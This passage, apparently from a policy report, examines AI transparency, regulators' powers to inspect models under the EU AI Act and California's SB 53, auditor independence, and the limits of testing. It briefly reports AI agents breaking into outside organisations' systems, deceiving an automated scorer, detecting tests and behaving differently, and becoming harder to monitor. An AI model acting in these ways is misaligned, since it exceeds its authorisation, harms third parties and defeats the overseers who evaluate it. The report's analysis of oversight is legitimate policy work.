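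Merging models causes a similar problem. People can combine two models with the same architecture by averaging their weights, without further training. The result may behave differently from both, so neither model's test results are a reliable guide to its behavior. Its training data is everything used to train either model, but if one of the original model cards is blank or missing, nobody downstream can reconstruct the full list of data. Seven of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed which other models their model depended on.

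A developer can also change a model that customers use over the internet. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which Wan and colleagues also cite, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. The March version answered 84% correctly and the June version 51%. A product that relied on the earlier behaviour could have stopped working without any change to its own code.

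Every company in the Index published a log of changes, but at least six had no public policy on how they number and retire versions. Amazon had such a policy in 2024, when it promised to notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said it did not publicly disclose a versioning policy for its newer Nova models, although its cloud service labels each model's lifecycle stage. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) describes model cards as static checklists that are hard to maintain from one version to the next.

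Customers can protect themselves to some extent by saving a set of test cases and running them regularly. A random set of 500 will almost certainly detect an update that breaks 1% of all cases, but has only about a 5% chance of detecting one that breaks one case in 10,000. Customers still need the developer to tell them about rare but serious changes.

### Disclosure and explanation

Some critics think the demand for explanations has made secrecy worse. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, distinguish between disclosure and communication. A company discloses when it releases the original material, such as a dataset or the minutes of a meeting, and communicates when it describes material it keeps hidden. When it communicates, the company decides what to include, and nobody outside can check whether the account is accurate. If lawmakers accept such explanations as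 transparency, they may see no need to make companies release the originals.

The Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to assess claims for childcare benefits. The algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and some wrongly accused families went bankrupt. When victims challenged the decisions, officials told them that they could not access the information the algorithm had used.

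Busuioc and colleagues wrote about a draft of the AI Act. The final law added public summaries of training data, but developers write those too. By the researchers' standard, system cards of any length are also communication, as are most of the answers that earn points in the Index. Only a few indicators, such as those for releasing weights or code, require the original material.

Their criticism applies to explanations that a company writes about itself, but not to outsiders' interpretability research on a model with public weights, because anyone with the skill can repeat that work. Disclosure cannot replace such research, since releasing a model's weights does not show why it makes mistakes.

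Alondra Nelson, a social scientist who used to lead the White House science office, gave a talk in 2026 called "Algorithmic Agnotology", a reference to the study of how people produce and maintain ignorance. According to *When the black box problem becomes the default message*, a post on the forum LessWrong, she argued that the industry seems to deliberately blur what nobody can know about AI with what companies know but withhold. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* similarly treats deliberate secrecy as the most consequential kind of opacity. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* accuses the industry of exaggerating the mystery, but accepts that the inner workings of neural networks are poorly understood.

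The companies' answers to the Index give limited support to the charge of blurring. When the researchers asked specific questions, companies mostly admitted to withholding the answers. For 27 indicators, Anthropic described the information as "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose information for 33. Google came closer to what Nelson describes when it explained its silence on environmental impact by the lack of standard methods for measuring it, though IBM and Writer both reported the energy and water used in training. Blurring may be more common in speeches and interviews, where companies aren't asked about specific facts one at a time.

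### Reasons for withholding information

Google also gave the Index more specific reasons for secrecy. It argued that competitors could work out how it had built a model from the amount of training computation and the model's size, architecture and data summary. It also argued that attackers might use the same facts to find weaknesses, or plant harmful material in a data source they knew Google used.

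These concerns are reasonable for some facts. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that companies can also use trade secrecy, or the fear that people will game a system, to hide behaviour that serves their own interests. Outsiders who cannot see the information cannot easily tell whether the stated reason is genuine. One way to test it is to ask what a competitor or attacker could do with each fact. A competitor could learn something useful from the details of a training run, but much less about how to build a model from the results of a test for harmful advice. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights from theft, so even security measures can be discussed in general terms. Where publication would do real damage, the developer could give the information confidentially to an authority.

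Another objection is that most people cannot use raw material. Busuioc and colleagues accept that it is harder to read than a summary, and that citizens often cannot hold an organisation to account by themselves, but say that journalists, lawyers and researchers can interpret it for everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz already does this with system cards, in reviews so long that Campsie and colleagues compare some of them to books. But depending on a few unpaid or independent readers is risky when several companies release models in the same week.

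Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, want companies to decide first who will read a disclosure and what decision it should inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, whose disclosure recommendations the article discusses, and the organisation is a client of Allison-Hope's. One of their examples is Anthropic's reports on attempts to misuse Claude, which are meant to help governments, security teams and other developers stop similar attempts. Mamirov and colleagues propose a standard, machine-readable set of 20 to 30 facts about every high-impact model, so that buyers can compare models without reading hundreds of pages.

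A short form would help the company that summarises patients' notes choose a model, but the developer would still decide what to write in it. Someone must be able to check the form against the test results and data records behind it. If the developer keeps those records secret, a standard format will help readers compare its claims with those of other developers, but not verify them.

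## What regulators have demanded and been able to check

A regulator with legal powers can demand the records behind a developer's claims, and sometimes the model itself. The European Union has given itself wide powers to do this for general-purpose AI models. American rules rely more on companies' own reports and on auditors the companies hire. Bank supervisors have examined models for much longer, and some of their advisers now suggest accepting models that nobody can fully explain.

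### The EU's powers over developers

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The table is based on *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which explains the four main articles.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
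| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests sent from August onwards |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None announced |
| 93 | Order a developer to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| 101 | Fine a developer | None announced |

An evaluation under Article 92 is usually a second step, taken when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether it is complying. Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

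The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, for breaking the rules, for refusing access to a model, or for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer. Fines for false answers could make developers more truthful, but only if the Commission can recognise a false answer. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it thinks it has a 2% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €12 million, which may be less than it would lose by telling the truth.

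Regulators cannot yet enforce most of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (those that are not part of a regulated product such as a machine) because EU lawmakers postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. From that date, some organisations that use such systems must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

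### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives 29 August. That date cannot be right, because the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests in an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

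The Commission asked companies about two subjects, though press reports often describe a single round of questions to more than 30 companies. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and it approached those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. These questions covered how developers protect a model from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

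The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had not written to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but Cornelißen cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies outside these informal talks. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer, may therefore have received no formal request in August.

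They received one by October. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

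A company can answer most of these questions if it is willing to disclose the information, because it can count its incidents and list its new procedures. The question about monitoring is harder because a developer may not know how much of the model's reasoning is left out of its written output. Even an honest answer may therefore leave the Commission uncertain.

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said publicly that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

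### Access to the model itself

The European Commission has a broad legal right to inspect AI models. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists the access the Commission can demand, including a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. Its evaluators could therefore train probes or alter a model's activations, which few outsiders can do with a leading commercial model.

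The developer may also have to switch off any logging that would let it trace what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read their test questions, work out what they suspect and prepare a defence.

The list does not mention training data, which was crucial to success in Anthropic's early auditing game. The Commission would have to request this data as information under Article 91 or argue that it falls within employees' access. Access may also come too late, because the developer may already have shut the model down, as OpenAI had before METR's investigation.

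So far ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, seems to have done the EU's hands-on testing. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September ENISA had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic had earlier offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. A company that offers access can choose the model and the conditions, whereas under Article 92 the Commission chooses them.

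### The AI Office's staff

Regulators can make little use of access without staff who can interpret what they find. Pisonero Hernández reports a parliamentary reply in which Virkkunen said that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Virkkunen replied before the Office gained its enforcement powers and did not say how many of the unit's staff evaluate models.

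METR's three investigators spent six days on one part of one incident and still lacked time to check some of their results. An AI Office team could run a few investigations of that size at once, but not one for every developer it supervises. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement and is not neutral, but the workload supports its view that the office needs more staff.

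The Office can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts, who held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control and becoming harder to monitor, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Members can alert the Office to risks and advise on methods, but they serve part-time alongside other jobs.

Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results. Both are good places to start, because an inspector can compare a claim about computing with electricity bills and cloud invoices, and can rerun a test, without an explanation of how the model works.

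### Models used only inside a company

The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, and OpenAI did not intend to release one of the two models involved. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's commentary argues that the duties to document a model, test it and report serious incidents apply only once the developer has put it on the market, so an unreleased model might be exempt from all of them. Constantin reports that lawyers also think the Act does not cover such testing.

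The Commission has counterarguments. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, well before any sale. OpenAI also later released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the Commission could ask what OpenAI learned about it in testing. No court has decided the question yet. Even so, the strongest measures in Article 93 would do little about a purely internal model, because a company cannot withdraw from the market something it never sold.

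Internal models also raise a circular problem that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identified. A regulator may need certain information to establish that it has the authority to ask for that same information.

Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model could pose systemic risk. A common estimate of the computation used in training is

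6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

If an outside analyst believes that an internal model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. If the analyst believes it was trained on 20 trillion, the estimate is 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the law would apply. The developer can look up the number of tokens but may treat it as a trade secret, and could answer a demand for it by saying that the regulator has not shown that the law covers the model.

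The AI Act tries to avoid this by requiring developers to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold. Notification works when developers are honest and accept that the Act applies to them. The problem is also smaller with companies such as OpenAI, which already answer to the Commission because they sell models that the Act covers. It would be worst with a laboratory that sold nothing and used a powerful model only for its own research.

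Information from outside a company can give regulators grounds to question it. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream developers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Victims and researchers can also expose a company's internal activity. Cornelißen notes that on 11 September, researchers disclosed an attack that OpenAI's agents had made in May on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Lawmakers could also base the power to ask questions on something visible from outside, such as a company's revenue or its purchases of AI chips, and leave more detailed questions about each model until the company has answered the initial ones.

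### California's SB 53

California has gone further than the EU in asking explicitly about internal use. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

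- publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

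The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is much less than 3% of turnover for the largest developers.

The summaries give officials nonpublic information about models. But the company writes them, and SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services a right to check them by inspecting the model. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it.

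The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the term suggests. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and so does harm from a materialised catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in is not known to have injured anyone. It might qualify under another part, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. METR found that the agents had tried to deceive an automated scorer, not people. A company would make the first decision about whether it had to report the incident, and could reasonably argue either way.

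Huxiu notes that SB 53 counts both the first training run and later training towards its computing threshold, and that an Illinois law lists development among the activities that trigger its duties. But most of the disclosure duties in these state laws begin when a company deploys a model.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

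The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with published accounting rules, so two competent auditors should reach similar conclusions. Without a comparable standard, an AI auditor has to agree with the client on what to examine, as METR did with OpenAI. The January standards may partly fix this, but auditors mostly use standards for internal controls to check whether a company follows its procedures. A company could follow all its procedures and still have a model with an undiscovered flaw.

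### Bank supervisors and models they cannot explain

Banks have used statistical models for decades to set prices, approve loans and work out how much capital they need. Supervisors expect a bank to document each model, have people who did not build it challenge it, and compare its predictions with results. American guidance from 2011 made "conceptual soundness" part of this review. For a simple credit model, a reviewer can ask why more debt lowers a score by a given amount and judge whether the reason makes sense, but a neural network has no list of such relationships to review.

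Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports bank and insurance supervisors around the world. They find that model-risk rules seldom mention explainability but assume it in their requirements for documentation, validation and independent review. A bank using a complex AI model may be unable to meet these requirements. The usual explanation tools do not solve this, because their explanations can be inaccurate or unstable and may not hold for other cases. Meeting the requirements is harder still when a bank buys its model from another company and cannot see how it was built.

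They suggest that supervisors let a bank use a model with limited explainability if it performs better than the alternatives and the bank manages the risks with safeguards such as closer monitoring, better control of data and human oversight. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could allow AI only for certain types of exposure or impose an output floor.

An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can lower its capital requirement, so a supervisor can limit the damage from a mistake in the model without knowing what the mistake is. International rules already include a floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it must hold, can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. Suppose the formula gives risk-weighted assets of €100 million and the bank's opaque model gives €50 million. The bank has to use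 €72.5 million. If it must hold capital worth 8% of that, it needs €5.8 million instead of the €4 million its model implies.

The floor also makes a good model less useful, because a bank that really has only €50 million of risk can't count the last €22.5 million of the reduction. The floor protects the bank's depositors but not its applicants, since a bank could meet any capital floor with a model that rejects people because of their postcode.

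The paper makes a policy argument and does not measure how often these safeguards catch a faulty model. It also concerns a field where supervisors have the unusual advantage of a standard formula to fall back on. No such formula exists for the answers a chatbot should give. The institute's other recommendation, that supervisors train their staff to assess AI models, applies more widely.

### The audit gap

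Seth and Sankarapu listed 21 governance instruments, such as laws and standards, to show that the audit gap is widespread. They compared the access each one assumes with the access independent evaluators had in 2024 and 2025.

Seth and Sankarapu's basic argument is sound, since evaluators cannot rule out a hidden objective just by sending a model questions. But how many of the 21 instruments presume too much access depends on interpretation. The AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art. This could mean ordinary testing of the model's answers, or it could include studying its internals. Laws rarely specify the evidence they require in technical terms, so Seth and Sankarapu had to use their own judgement.

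With only 21 instruments, reclassifying one would change the overall share by nearly five percentage points. Lawyers who had not seen the original coding could test it by classifying the same texts and reporting how often they agreed. Similarly, two researchers separately score each answer in Stanford's transparency index. The count also gives every instrument equal weight, although a binding law with fines matters more than a voluntary standard.

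The evidence on access is already out of date for one important evaluator, the Commission. Since August 2026, it has had the right to demand weights, source code and control over a running model. This has largely closed the legal part of the gap for the Commission, but a practical gap remains because it has not yet announced an evaluation under these powers and may have too few staff to carry out many.

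The gap remains for everyone else. The new rules give no access to independent researchers whom the Commission has not appointed. State officials in California receive summaries. METR had extensive records but no working model, so its access does not fit on a simple scale from black-box to white-box.

More access also does not guarantee an answer. Analysts with complete access to a small model still produced contradictory circuits for the same behaviour. Regulators could give evaluators all the access a rule presumes and find that the methods still could not show whether a hidden objective exists. Regulators would then need to require something else.

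### The case for testing performance instead

Some researchers think that demanding explanations is a mistake and that regulators should ask for proof that a system works. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) makes this case for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium for mood disorders without fully knowing why it works. Evidence that the drugs helped served patients better than a plausible theory would have. Doctors have often adopted treatments because the theory behind them was convincing, and trials later showed that the treatments did not work.

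Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A common tool highlights the part of an X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to a sign of disease or to something irrelevant in the same place. Doctors tend to assume the model had a sensible reason and trust it more. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation on varied groups of patients instead of relying on such explanations, though they accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model as a whole.

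Experiments on over-reliance support the worry about individual explanations. Validation also produces results that another team can repeat, and it requires less access to the model. A hospital can compare a model's predictions with its own patients' outcomes without seeing the weights.

Some failures don't show up in a model's results. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and rejects 300, including 60 from people who would have repaid but were rejected because of their postcode. The lender has repayment records only for the 700 people it accepted, so it never learns about the 60, and the model may look excellent. To find the problem, a regulator could change the postcode on rejected applications and see whether the model then accepts them, or have the lender approve a random sample of them and see how many repay.

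Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 3 million random tests, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in a million. At that rate, a service that answered a billion questions a day could still give up to 1,000 dangerous answers daily. If users deliberately search for a weakness, the rate on random questions is a poor predictor of how soon they will find one.

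Test results may also be a less reliable guide to behaviour in use for AI models than for drugs, because some models appear to detect tests and may behave differently in them. Developers change models after release, whereas an approved drug keeps the same ingredients. The case for validation is therefore strongest for a fixed model that makes many similar predictions, such as the risk of death after a stroke, that can later be checked against outcomes. It is weakest for a general-purpose agent whose worst behaviour is rare and may depend on whether it detects signs of a test.

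### Auditors' independence and competence

Someone has to check the explanations or test results that regulators ask for, and auditors who depend on a company for their income have a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence of this from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

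For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because several things changed at once, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Repeating the measurements may have mattered as much as who paid the auditors, and it is the hardest part to copy in AI, where there is often no agreed measurement to repeat.

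Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment. The EU's arrangement is closer to the reform, because the Commission appoints the outside experts who evaluate models for it. When it assesses their independence, it has to consider any shared ownership, management, staff or funding, and any contract with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. These links do not automatically disqualify an expert. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly shows that the expert does not meet the criteria.

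A stricter rule that excluded everyone with a past connection to AI companies would make the Commission's evaluators more independent, but fewer of them would have ever examined a frontier model. The people who know most about testing these models have usually learned by working with the companies that make them. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the EU's Scientific Panel, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Another member, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest so that others can judge such links.

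Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR, for example, wanted companies to remain willing to invite investigators, and this influenced some of its drafting. An evaluator appointed by the Commission has less reason to worry about offending a developer, because the developer must grant access even if it disliked the last report.

An independent auditor may still be incompetent, and qualifications are a poor guide to competence in a field with so few established methods. In the UK institute's sandbagging game, skilled auditors with ample access wrongly flagged all three benign models in the first phase. The Commission could test candidates for its list of experts on a set of models, some with planted flaws, and record their misses and false alarms. Planted flaws may not resemble real ones, but the test would still identify candidates who flag every model.
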